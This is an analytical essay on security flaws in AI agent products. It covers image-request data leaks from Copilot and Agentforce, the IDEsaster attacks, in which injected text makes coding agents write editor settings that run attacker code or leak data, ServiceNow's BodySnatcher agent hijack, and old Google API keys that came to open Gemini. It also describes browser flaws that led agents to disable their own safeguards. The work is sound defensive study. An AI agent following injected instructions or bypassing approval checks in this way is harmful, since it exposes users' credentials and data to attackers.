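Arguably, none of this needs a new theory, since companies have restricted outbound traffic for decades. If Salesforce had removed the expired domain and Microsoft had kept relays off Copilot's list, neither published attack would have worked, even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, had already seen similar leaks through image requests in a dozen products.

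The objection is right about the remedy. Embrace The Red goes further and describes the outbound channel as the only part of Copilot where enforcement is realistic. Enforcement elsewhere is unrealistic because Copilot has to read private data and outside email to do its job, and prompt injection has no reliable fix.

Many products can't work if all outside addresses are blocked. TechNadu lists agents that Salesforce's new rule might disrupt, including those that show images from other sites, link to another company's documentation or refer customers to an outside feedback form. Agentforce Coworker, a newer Salesforce agent, removes web addresses from its answers by default. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* therefore tells customers who connect an outside source, such as Google Drive, to add it to the trusted list before they can finish importing its data. Each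 approval makes the product more useful but also gives a future attacker another address to examine.

Some suppliers have accepted the loss of function. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying clickable links after a similar flaw. Organisations can turn off images and links in agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio tool, according to Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs*. Losing these features matters little for an agent that answers questions about holiday allowance, but it would matter more for one whose job is to find documents and link to them.

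Outbound traffic can also leave from a network the customer does not control. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. The research agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the request never crossed the employer's network. The employer's firewall couldn't block it, and the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. In EchoLeak, the browser's request did cross the employer's network, but it went to Teams, which few companies using Microsoft 365 could practically block.

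Google and OpenAI have tried a narrower restriction. According to Embrace The Red, their assistants open an address without the user's involvement only if it appears in a search index of public pages. If an attacker gets an assistant to write text from a private email into a new address, that address is unlikely to be in the index, so the assistant probably won't open it. The assistant can still use much of the public web, such as ordinary news articles, which are probably indexed. Embrace The Red recommends the method to Microsoft but warns that small amounts of data can still get out.

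## When an ordinary feature becomes a route for attack

The Teams service in EchoLeak was working as intended when it fetched an outside image. Many features of older software also work as intended, and are safe as long as the person using them is the kind of user their makers had in mind.

Suppose the accounting program has a folder of report templates. A template can contain a script that calculates totals, and the program runs the script as soon as someone saves the template. Only the bookkeeper saves templates, so only the bookkeeper's scripts run. If the supplier adds an agent that can save files, a customer might use a note to persuade the agent to save a template containing the customer's own script, which the program would then run.

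A bug is behaviour the makers did not intend, such as leaving part of an invoice where other people can read it, whereas the template feature works as the manual describes. A programmer can fix the invoice bug without removing anything customers use, but can't make the template feature safe that way. Like many risky features, it probably has no CVE or severity score to revisit, but it can still be dormant in the same way as a bug.

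### The IDEsaster research

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a code editor that usually also runs, tests and checks code. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a study of IDEs with AI agents. According to The Hacker News, in about six months he found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which had CVE identifiers.

Marzouk counted more than ten affected products, including Cursor and Windsurf, two editors designed around AI; Kiro, an editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS); and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot in EchoLeak. Every product he tested was vulnerable, which he told The Hacker News was the most surprising result. Marzouk works for Microsoft, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, which interviewed him. Microsoft owns GitHub and makes Visual Studio Code, the editor many of these products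 depend on.

The attacks generally began with text from an outsider, which steered the agent into doing something it was allowed to do, such as writing a file. An old feature of the editor then reacted to the file. Earlier attacks on coding agents had often changed the agent's own configuration. In IDEsaster, the agent changed files that the editor acted on, so a supplier that had protected only the agent's configuration was still exposed.

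It is unclear how many of the 30 vulnerabilities fit this pattern. The Hacker News introduces them all as combinations of prompt injection and legitimate features, but it gives only a selection of examples, covering 10 of the 24 CVEs. Some of these examples also relied on an ordinary bug in the agent, a faulty tool for reading files.

### Three features that react to a file

One of the features fetches remote schemas. A data file can give the web address of a schema, which the editor downloads to point out mistakes in the file. This request can leak data in its address, like the image requests in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak.

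Another such feature is project settings, which are stored with the code so that everyone on a team shares them. Some set which program the editor uses for a job such as checking code for errors. An agent that can rewrite these settings may be able to make the editor run an attacker's program. This could happen even if the agent has to ask before running a command itself, because it only needs permission to write a file.

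Multi-folder workspaces let a developer open several projects together, with shared settings that can override each project's own. The shared settings pose the same danger as project settings but are stored in a different place. Until version 3.26.0, Roo Code, an add-on for Visual Studio Code, protected the shared settings less well than project settings, according to a security advisory by mrubens (2025).

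The schema feature could leak data, while the other two could let an attacker run code on the developer's computer. Developers' computers are attractive targets because they often store credentials for other systems, and an attacker who controls one may be able to tamper with the software its owner is writing.

### Why auto-approval matters

The auto-approval setting lets the agent act without asking the user first. The attacks that ran code depended on auto-approval of file writes, which The Hacker News reports was on by default for files inside the open project. A developer could therefore be exposed without choosing a risky setting. In CVSS terms, auto-approval changes the user interaction metric from "required" to "none".

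The default had a sensible purpose. An agent may read and edit dozens of files in one task, and asking about each would be tedious. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* gives this reason for letting some tools run without confirmation. Developers could also review each edit afterwards and undo it.

But the agent saved the edit before the developer saw the buttons to keep or undo it, so any feature that watched the file could already have reacted. When a GitHub researcher tested this on Copilot in 2025, a program started before anyone could review the change. Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported similar problems to GitHub, so the finding does not rest on Marzouk's work alone.

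Requiring approval before the agent saves anything would stop the attacks that run code, provided the developer noticed what was wrong with the edit. But it might not stop the schema leak. According to Resilient Cyber's summary of the interview, data still got out in Marzouk's tests when previews and approvals were turned on. The summary gives no reason, but the editor may have fetched the schema to display the proposed file.

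Marzouk also told Resilient Cyber that developers tire of approving hundreds of actions and turn off the approval requests. GitHub (2026) made that easier in its February 2026 release, which let users turn on auto-approval for every tool from the chat box. GitHub suggested combining this with a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach.

### One editor behind many products

Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified versions of Visual Studio Code, while Roo Code and the best-known version of GitHub Copilot run inside it. All five got their schema fetching, project settings and multi-folder workspaces from Visual Studio Code, so an attack on one was likely to work on the others with few changes.

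Marzouk's total of more than 30 vulnerabilities is good evidence that the weakness was widespread, but a poor measure of how many different flaws there were. The ten CVEs that The Hacker News lists under the pattern involve only three kinds of editor feature.

Some of these attacks also worked on products that are not built on Visual Studio Code. The schema leak affected Junie, an agent from JetBrains, which makes its own editors. The settings attack worked on Zed, another independent editor, though Zed does read some project files written for Visual Studio Code. Competing editors have similar features because developers want them, so changing Visual Studio Code alone would not have protected everyone.

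### How the suppliers responded

The table shows the responses The Hacker News lists for each kind of feature. The article gives only examples, so "Not listed" does not mean that a product was safe.

| Product | Remote schemas | Project settings | Multi-folder workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE | CVE | CVE |
| Roo Code | CVE | CVE | CVE |
| GitHub Copilot | No CVE | CVE | CVE |
| Junie | CVE | Not listed | Not listed |
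| Zed | Not listed | CVE | Not listed |
| Kiro | No CVE | Not listed | Not listed |
| Claude Code | Documented warning | Documented warning | Not listed |

The suppliers' responses differ most in the schema column. Three suppliers treated the leak as a vulnerability in their product, two products got no CVE, and Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, responded with a warning. Someone who searched only CVE records would have found the problem in Cursor but not in Kiro.

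#### Fixes without a CVE

AWS fixed a related flaw in Kiro on 1 August 2025. Injected instructions could make Kiro run an attacker's code through its settings files without first prompting the user, even in Supervised mode, the more cautious of its two modes. After the fix, Kiro prompted the user only in Supervised mode. AWS described the flaw two months later in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin in which it thanks Marzouk under his online name, MaccariTA. The bulletin gives no CVE for this flaw and does not mention schemas.

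AWS also fixed flaws in Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant, without issuing CVEs. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* compares one of them with CVE-2025-53773, the settings flaw in GitHub Copilot. Both flaws let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer, but only Microsoft issued a CVE.

AWS described a later flaw in Kiro differently. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), published in June, describes an agent that could write to places from which the editor would run commands when someone opened the folder. The 2025 flaw followed the same general pattern with different files. In 2025 AWS wrote that an attacker needed "local system access" to inject instructions, but in 2026 it described the possible attackers as remote and unauthenticated, meaning they needed no account. AWS did not explain the difference, but the later description fits prompt injection better.

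#### A warning, then a partial restriction

Anthropic's first response, in *VS Code Extension (Beta)*, was to warn users that Claude Code, when allowed to edit files automatically, might change configuration files that the editor then runs. This could bypass Claude Code's requests for permission to run commands. Anthropic suggested approving edits by hand and opening unfamiliar projects in the editor's restricted mode.

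A warning leaves the feature working for people who want it, but helps only those who read the warning and change how they work. By September 2026, Anthropic also had Claude Code treat certain locations as protected. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists them, and they include the folders where editors keep project settings. In the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically, Claude Code now asks the user before writing to these locations.

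In auto mode, the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans, a second AI model usually decides whether to allow the agent's actions, instead of the user. This model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. An attacker's text in those sources therefore can't reach the second model directly, though the model can still be wrong. Anthropic also offers a mode that skips these checks and recommends it only for isolated machines.

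#### Lists of sensitive files

Other suppliers adopted similar fixes. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) added a confirmation step before an agent edits certain files, including many configuration files. Cursor lets agents edit most project files without approval but requires it for configuration files. It also warns that if a developer's software reloads changed files automatically, an agent's edits may run before anyone reviews them.

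This keeps most of the convenience of auto-approval, since agents spend far more time editing code than settings. However, the supplier has to identify every file that could make a feature do something harmful. Roo Code protected one set of settings but not another, and AWS had to restrict Kiro's file writing again within a year.

Even a complete list would not cover every way of changing a file. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the editor's approval requests don't guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and that auto-approval modes can bypass these requests.

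### "Secure for AI" and the older trust prompts

Marzouk thinks suppliers made this mistake because they left the underlying editor out of their threat models (their accounts of what an attacker might do). He told The Hacker News that they treated its features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years". He proposes a principle called "Secure for AI", under which suppliers would make products secure by design and by default, and would also consider how someone might abuse their AI components over time.

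He expects to find the same gap in cloud services, collaboration tools and the systems that build and test software automatically. His prediction about build and test systems already had some support. Researchers at the security company Aikido had found that outsiders could use prompt injection to make agents in some automated GitHub workflows misuse privileged tools.

#### What Microsoft knew in 2021

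The history of Visual Studio Code counts against the claim that suppliers thought these features were safe. In 2021 Microsoft began asking users whether they trusted a project's authors before the editor would run anything from it. In *Workspace Trust*, Dias (2021) explained the decision on behalf of the editor's developers and described several ways a malicious project could run code on a developer's computer, some of them before the developer had opened any source code. In all of these, he wrote, the tools were "working as they were designed".

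Microsoft had previously added a separate warning for each danger as people reported it. Dias called this a losing game of Whack-a-Mole because users kept facing slightly different questions. The new prompt replaced these with one decision about the whole project. If the user did not trust the project's authors, the editor would not run its tasks and would ignore some of its settings, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2021).

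So Microsoft knew by 2021 that project settings from a stranger could be dangerous. Visual Studio Code's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, explains that some settings name a program to run and could cause damage if they pointed to malicious code. A Visual Studio Code guide also tells add-on developers to check whether a project could supply a harmful value for any of their settings. A company that put an agent into this editor could have read about these risks.

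The evidence on schemas is weaker. Neither Dias's examples nor the 2021 list of restricted features includes the editor fetching a schema from the web. That feature looked like a harmless convenience, so Marzouk's explanation may well be right for it.

#### Why the prompts did not help

Before starting work, the user answers a trust prompt about who wrote the project. Developers opening their own code can correctly answer that they trust the author. But the agent may then read a stranger's bug report and change the project's settings on the stranger's behalf, and the user's answer no longer covers everything in the folder. Security researchers call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy.

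Microsoft designed the prompt to appear rarely. Users could trust a parent folder with one click, and the editor would not ask again about anything inside it. Dias kept all the code he had downloaded from Microsoft's own projects in one trusted folder. Trusting a whole folder worked well when trusted colleagues wrote nearly everything that went into it, but an agent can bring in changes from elsewhere.

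In February 2026, after attacks that used malicious projects, a Visual Studio Code team member known as Tyriar defended the editor's existing approach. He argued that running code from a project is part of what the editor is for, and that a user who doubts a project can decline to trust it. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) also quotes his point that turning off automatic tasks would not protect someone who went on to trust a malicious project. This is a fair reply to people who trust strangers' code, but it doesn't help a developer whose agent alters a trustworthy project.

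Visual Studio Code disables agents in untrusted folders, so refusing to trust the folder isn't practical for that developer. The restriction is useful while someone inspects an unfamiliar project, but anyone who wants the agent to work on it has to trust the folder, which also turns the project's settings and tasks back on.

Marzouk's claim therefore needs narrowing. Editor makers had assumed that a trusted project would stay trustworthy while someone worked on it, not that project settings were always harmless. Suppliers of agents kept that assumption when it was no longer true. "Secure for AI" is useful if it leads suppliers to look for such assumptions. But as Marzouk has publicly described it, it is a broad aim that gives little help in choosing which editor features to examine first.

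GitHub's account includes a clearer example of this failure. Visual Studio Code already had a list of trusted websites for another purpose, and the agent's tool for fetching web pages used the same list to decide when to fetch a page without asking the user. The check was also faulty, so an attacker's site could pass as a trusted one. GitHub and the editor's developers stopped the tool from using the list and made it ask the user before fetching an unfamiliar address.

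### Similar findings in 2026

Microsoft changed the trust prompt in mid-2026 so that people can look through a new folder safely and decide later whether to trust it. GitHub (2026) announced the change with the June releases. Microsoft had tried something similar before the 2021 launch, but testers ignored the quiet notices, thought they had broken the editor and spent their time trying to repair it. Microsoft has now accepted some of that inconvenience in return for a safer default.

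Some of the year's other flaws resemble the problem that trust prompts were meant to solve. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) describes CVE-2026-4295, which let a malicious project run code when a developer opened it in Kiro. Amazon Q Developer trusted a configuration file that came with a project, which put the developer's cloud credentials at risk. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that there was no evidence anyone had exploited that flaw. In both cases the project contained the hostile material from the start, so these flaws are weaker evidence that an agent made an old feature dangerous.

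Two reports from July 2026 are closer to IDEsaster. The security company Wiz found that an old file-system feature that lets one file name stand for another could undermine approval requests in six coding assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*). *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how trusted programs outside an agent's sandbox can react to files that the agent writes inside it.

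Built-in browsers have also created security problems. Visual Studio Code had a simple browser for testing websites on the developer's own computer, but it could also open outside sites. The GitHub researcher found in 2025 that an agent could use it to send out private data, and the editor now asks before opening a new address. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, November 2026) reported a wider group of browser flaws in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could use these flaws to steal credentials, read local files and get agents to turn off their own safeguards.

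## When old identity checks and keys gain new powers

A stolen credential, such as a password or an API key, is only as useful to an attacker as the access it gives. That access can grow long after the credential is issued, even though the credential stays the same.

Suppose the accounting program has a chat window where customers can ask for a copy of their latest invoice. It identifies customers by email address alone and sends the invoice only to that address. If an impostor types in a customer's address, the customer just gets an unwanted email. The supplier then connects the chat window to an agent that can change customers' bank details. The email check hasn't changed, but an impostor can now redirect a customer's refunds.

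The weak check made sense for the original chat window, since a stronger one would have annoyed customers and protected almost nothing. Whoever adds the agent may never look at the check, because it is in code they don't need to change.

A credential can also gain power because its permission is a general rule instead of a list of services. If a key opens every service in a company's account, it also opens any service added later, without anyone editing the key. The person who turns on the new service may not know the key exists.

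### ServiceNow's chatbot and its new agents

ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use for tasks such as ordering equipment and handling IT support requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, is older than its AI agents. It matches an employee's message to one of a set of fixed workflows, such as filing a support request. Because it cannot depart from the steps a developer wrote, it is not an agent in the sense used here, despite its name. Employees can reach it from outside programs such as Slack and Teams without logging in to ServiceNow.

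ServiceNow therefore has to verify that a message comes from an approved program and identify the employee who wrote it. The program can use a secret to authenticate. ServiceNow can then link the employee's outside identity to their ServiceNow account, and the chatbot acts with that account's permissions. Each connected program has its own configuration, which sets the secret and how identities are linked.

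The Now Assist AI Agents package adds true agents to the ServiceNow platform. It introduced configurations that let other companies' agents communicate with ServiceNow's. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found two faults in these configurations and named the resulting vulnerability BodySnatcher.

The configurations came with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could reach the chat interface of any organisation where the configurations were active. Linking to an employee's account then required only that employee's email address. An outsider who had the secret and the address could hold a conversation as that employee, bypassing the organisation's usual login checks.

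#### What an impostor could do without an agent

AppOmni judged the risk of these two faults alone "relatively minimal". The worst use Costello found was phishing. If the organisation had connected its support staff to the chatbot, an attacker could message a support worker in a trusted colleague's name, perhaps asking for a new account. The worker's replies went to a preset address outside the attacker's control, so the attacker couldn't answer questions.

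A network attack scores 4.3 under CVSS 3.1, just above the low band, if it needs no account, depends on a support worker's cooperation and causes a small loss of integrity.

AppOmni's judgement that the impersonation alone was mild is plausible, but AppOmni discovered the vulnerability, and a mild starting point makes the final result more striking. It also doesn't fully explain the judgement. The chatbot's ordinary workflows include ordering hardware and resetting passwords, which an impostor might have found some use for. Perhaps the new configurations did not offer those workflows, or they were of little use to someone who could not see the replies. ServiceNow published one score for the whole vulnerability and none for the impersonation alone.

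#### What the agent added

Costello found that the chat interface could also start AI agents, through an internal workflow that customers could not normally inspect. Any active agent would run if the user had the required permissions, even if no administrator had deployed it to a suitable chat channel, a step that people who knew the platform had generally thought was necessary. An impostor could therefore run an agent by impersonating a user who had those permissions.

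The package included example agents, one of which could create any kind of record. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, so this agent could create an administrator. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new account with full privileges, which he then took over. An attacker who did the same could have reached nearly everything the organisation kept on the platform, such as customers' financial details or employees' health information.

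The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record, but ServiceNow had already accepted the attacker as the administrator on the basis of the email check, so the attacker could give that confirmation. In code editors, by contrast, approval requests reach the developer whose computer is at risk.

BodySnatcher also differs from EchoLeak and ForcedLeak in that it involved no prompt injection. Costello directly gave the agent instructions that an administrator was entitled to give. A model that ignored all hostile text in emails and web pages would still have carried them out.

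MITRE's CVE record (2026) gives CVE-2025-12420 a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. ServiceNow classed the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, not as a failure to check identity. This fits AppOmni's account, in which the faulty check mattered mainly because of the agent behind it.

#### The fix

AppOmni reported the vulnerability on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the shared secret and removing the record-creating agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts for customers and sent patches to partners and to customers who host their own.

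AppOmni told customers on ServiceNow's cloud that they didn't need to do anything, but ServiceNow was more cautious in the CVE record. ServiceNow also provided updates to hosted customers with "unique configurations" and advised anyone who had not yet applied an update to do so promptly.

ServiceNow emailed its customers on the day of the fix, but the public CVE record did not appear until 12 January 2026. Two days later, CISA recorded no known exploitation, and SC Media also reported that nobody had observed any. An attack before the fix could still have gone unnoticed, because the attacker would have appeared in the system as a legitimate employee.

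Costello considers the repairs sound but narrow. Customers can build agents just as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed, and their own integrations may link accounts just as loosely. He recommends requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from an authenticator app, when someone links an account. He thinks this would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. Requiring everyone to log in through the company's central system would not have been enough, because an attacker could have told the agent to create another way in.

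AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject, and its report ends by promoting AgentGuard, its product for protecting ServiceNow agents. The report calls BodySnatcher the most severe "AI-driven" vulnerability found so far but does not compare it with others, so that claim deserves little weight. AppOmni also says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected products, but that figure does not show how many had the faulty configurations switched on. The technical findings are better supported, because ServiceNow fixed the vulnerability within a week, credited Costello and rated the flaw critical.

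#### Whether the flaw was dormant

Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, describes BodySnatcher as centring on both the chat interface and the agent package. The chat interface is the older of the two, and the flaw looks at first like an old chatbot flaw that an agent made dangerous.

But the two faults Costello found, the shared secret and the loose linking, were in configurations that came with the agent package, so they were not dormant bugs, which have to be in the product before the agent is added. AppOmni traces the faults to version 5.0.24 of the package, while the CVE record lists affected versions from 5.0.26. Both starting points suggest that earlier releases did not have the faults, so some customers may have had agents before they had the faults.

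The CVE record gives some support to the other view, that the older software had a weakness of its own. It lists every version of the chat interface before the fix as affected, and ServiceNow released corrected versions of that component too. But the listing may only mean that nobody worked out which early versions were safe, and the record has no details of what ServiceNow changed in the interface.

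The option to link accounts by email address alone is the best candidate for a dormant weakness. AppOmni describes linking as an existing feature of the chat interface that the agent package used insecurely, and customers could have required a stronger check. Weak linking might have been acceptable for a chatbot that mostly files support requests. If so, it resembles the code editors' project settings, which were designed for a less risky use.

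BodySnatcher is good evidence that an agent can turn a weak identity check into a route to full control, but poor evidence about old bugs, because ServiceNow introduced the faulty configurations to support the agents. AppOmni's phrase "relatively minimal" refers to the effect the faults would have had in a product without agents, and there is no sign that ServiceNow ever released them in one.

### Google's public keys and Gemini

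A website that displays a Google map contains an API key, which any visitor can find in the page's code. Google uses the key to identify which customer's project to bill. In Google's cloud service, a project groups the services a customer uses, along with their keys and charges.

For more than a decade, Google told developers that they could publish its API keys. Its instructions for Maps told them to paste the key into their web pages, and the security checklist for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, stated that API keys were not secrets. Leon cites both examples in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a report that the security company Truffle Security published in February 2026. According to PPC Land, this advice was still in place on 26 February 2026.

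Someone could always copy a published Maps key and use it at its owner's expense, as Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) explains. Owners could reduce that risk by restricting the key to their own website. But the key did not give a stranger access to private files, so Google's advice was reasonable for the services it covered.

Google then used the same kind of key for Gemini, its family of AI models. A key worked for every service switched on in its project unless the owner had restricted it to particular services. A developer might have published a Maps key three years earlier, as instructed. If a colleague switched on Gemini in the same project for an experiment, the published key would work for Gemini too, with no warning from Google to either of them.

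Anyone who copied the key could then read files the project had uploaded to Gemini and material stored for reuse in later requests. They could also run up charges or use up the project's allowance, which would stop its own Gemini features from working. They could not read the company's other documents, so the harm depended on what the company had given to Gemini.

Willison (2026) pointed out that Google had made Maps keys, which are meant to be public, interchangeable with Gemini keys, which must be kept secret.

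#### How many keys Truffle Security found

To find out how common this was, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive containing about 700 tebibytes of web pages. It found 2,863 keys that Gemini would accept. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies, international recruitment firms and Google itself.

The clearest example is one of Google's own keys, which Truffle Security found on the public website of a Google product. The researchers used the Internet Archive to show that the key had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. Nothing on the page used AI, but Gemini accepted the key and responded when the researchers sent a harmless request for the list of available models.

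The full count is harder to interpret. Leon describes the keys as originally published for services such as Maps, but he gives dates only for Google's own keys. Some of the others may have been created after their projects began using Gemini, in which case they were never harmless, although their owners may have thought they were. A working key also does not show that the project had stored anything private in Gemini.

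Other limits make the count too low. Common Crawl covers only part of the web and excludes the code inside mobile apps. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* reports that another security company, Quokka, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. That figure shows how widely developers publish keys, but not how many of those keys opened Gemini.

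#### From "intended" to a bug

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. This was correct in a narrow sense, since an unrestricted key is supposed to work for every service in its project. Owners could have restricted their keys, and Google's website showed a warning about unauthorised use when they created an unrestricted key.

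Leon calls this a privilege escalation, meaning that a credential gains powers it was not supposed to have, rather than a mistake in the customer's settings. He bases this on the order of events. The developer published the key when it was harmless and Google's instructions said to do so. Someone else's action later gave the key access to Gemini, and Google did not tell the developer.

This argument is stronger for keys that were older than their project's use of Gemini than for unrestricted keys created after Gemini was on, because the warning then described a danger that already existed. Leon treats the newer keys as a separate problem of unsafe default settings. The Hacker News (2026) quotes an outside comment that services can be "over-permissioned after the fact", which fits the older keys well.

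Google changed its position after Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December it reclassified the report from a "Customer Issue" to a "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun to block exposed keys from using Gemini and had promised to fix the underlying cause. On 13 January 2026 it classed the problem as a privilege escalation affecting one service. It was still working on that fix when the researchers' 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February.

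Truffle Security, like AppOmni, benefits from attention to the problem it found, because it makes TruffleHog, a program that searches for leaked keys, and recommends it in the report. But Google's eventual classification supports the central finding, and Google had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

#### A dormant flaw without an agent

Keys created before Gemini fit the definition of a dormant bug better than BodySnatcher does. An unrestricted key could already open every service, but this did little harm while the services were ones like Maps, and both Google and its customers relied on that when they published keys. Adding Gemini made those existing keys more dangerous. If the owner switches Gemini off, an old key is no more dangerous than it was before.

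Yet this case involves no agent. The attacker does not have to mislead a model or get it to use a tool, because the key gives direct access to Gemini. The same problem could have arisen with any other service that stored private data and charged for use. If Google had let the same keys open a new document store, for example, strangers could have read the documents.

This case is borderline for the subject because it doesn't show whether agents are easy to deceive. It shows that adding an AI service can make an old credential dangerous through an ordinary fault in access control, which a security review that looked only for prompt injection would miss. AI did contribute to the spread of the problem, since many companies were adding Gemini to projects that already had public keys, and AI services are expensive enough to make a stolen key worth using.

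#### Bills from stolen keys

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes developers who received large, unexpected bills. One told the company that an attacker had run up $1 million in charges, and a small business owner in Canada reported a bill of $10,000. A third wrote on Reddit that charges had reached $82,000 within 48 hours.

These are the victims' own accounts, and they do not establish that attackers used old public keys. The developer with the $82,000 bill described the theft of a Gemini key, which could have leaked in some other way. The accounts show how much an attacker with a working key can cost its owner, but they are weaker evidence of how often old keys' new powers were to blame.

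Google has since let developers set a monthly spending limit for each Gemini project. According to PPC Land, the limit takes about ten minutes to have an effect, and the customer pays for any usage in the meantime.

#### What Google has changed

Google dealt with the underlying cause in stages. Each of its new authorization keys belongs to a specific service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person. By default, these keys work only for Gemini. Google now calls the older type standard keys.

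| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Gemini began blocking unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time |
| 28 May | Google's website for Gemini developers began issuing only authorization keys |
| 19 June | Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted standard key |
| September | Planned date for Gemini to stop accepting all standard keys |

The June change matters most for old keys. Google said it was meant to prevent unauthorised use and unexpected bills. A forgotten Maps key with no restrictions can no longer be used to access Gemini, whatever services a colleague switches on. According to Truffle Security, Google also began requiring customers to choose at least one permitted service when they create a key through its main cloud website, so new keys created there no longer give access to everything by default.

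The June change did not cover standard keys whose owners had explicitly allowed them to use Gemini. A stranger could still use one of those keys if it was on a public web page. The September change would close that gap, but it is unclear whether it happened on time. In early September, Google's documentation still described it as a plan. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November, covers the May and June changes but does not mention the September cut-off.

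After the first report, Google took almost seven months to reject unrestricted keys, while ServiceNow replaced its shared secret in a week. The difference probably has more to do with who held the credentials than with diligence. ServiceNow had chosen the secret itself and hosted most of the affected systems. Google's customers had put their keys into websites and apps that Google did not control, and some were using unrestricted keys for legitimate Gemini features, so blocking those keys without notice would have broken working products.

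Google's Firebase planned to start rejecting Gemini requests on 2 November 2026 unless they included proof that they came from a genuine app, according to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026). Developers whose customers still use older versions of their apps can postpone this until 21 January 2027, but Firebase warns that their projects remain open to abuse until then.

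Google has separated the keys that open Gemini from Maps and Firebase keys, which remain standard keys according to DoiT, a cloud services company. Google's documentation now says, "Treat your Gemini API key like a password," the opposite of its old advice. Google has not tried to make Maps keys secret, which would be impractical while browsers need them to load maps.

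## Composition of permissions: the argument and its limits

Copilot's approved image servers, the code editors' project settings and Google's published keys were all reasonable until an AI product arrived beside them. Composition of permissions is the joining of permissions that are each acceptable alone into a combination that permits harm. The general argument that adding an agent has this effect goes as follows:

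1. People judged each part of the product safe given what that part could reach at the time.
2. An agent connects the content it reads to every tool it can call.
3. Code does not fix the agent's choices in advance.
4. So the earlier judgements no longer hold for the product with the agent in it.

### Whether anyone judged the parts

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes it as a daily chore for administrators to read bug reports and work out which ones matter on their own network. In one of its examples, an attacker needs local access to exploit a flaw and the company trusts everyone who has local access, so the network is safe from remote attackers. A maintainer could have dismissed the invoice bug on the same grounds. This reasoning fails once an agent with a local account acts on customers' emails, because the company trusts the account but not the customers.

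Often nobody had made any real judgement. For instance, nobody seems to have assessed Salesforce's expired domain. This hardly helps the supplier, because an unexamined part gives even less reason for confidence than one examined in the wrong setting.

A more serious exception is any part that was safe regardless of its surroundings, because the argument covers only parts whose safety depended on them. If a payment service checks every request as though an attacker had sent it, the judgement that it is safe still holds after an agent is added. In a 15-year-old product, it may take some work to find out which parts depended on their surroundings.

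### Whether an agent really connects everything

The second premise rests on how an agent chooses its next action. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of action at step t as:

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The model f assigns a probability to each possible action based on the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's memory M. The agent then samples one action. Once the agent has opened a customer's email, the email is part of Tr and can affect every later choice.

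A model may ignore hostile text, and suppliers sell filters meant to catch it, but the evidence on such defences is discouraging. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises how Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). Five of the defences had stopped every attack in a fixed set, but automated attacks that adapted to the defence got past them 71% to 99% of the time. In an online contest with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 people defeated all the defences.

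These tests are from October 2025, and newer defences may do better. They also gave the attackers many attempts and let them learn from each one. An attacker who sends a single email to a company can't see what its agent did with the message. But if the company uses a widely sold product, the attacker can probably buy a copy to practise on.

A designer can also act on the argument by giving the agent fewer tools, or by having it handle strangers' text in a separate session with no access to anything valuable. The premise then applies only to the tools whose use that text can still influence.

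### Whether old software was any more predictable

A reviewer can read the code of a conventional program and list which inputs lead to which actions. The accounting program's old chat window, for example, could only email an invoice to the address on file. With an agent, the reviewer can list the tools but not the order in which the agent will use them or for what purpose.

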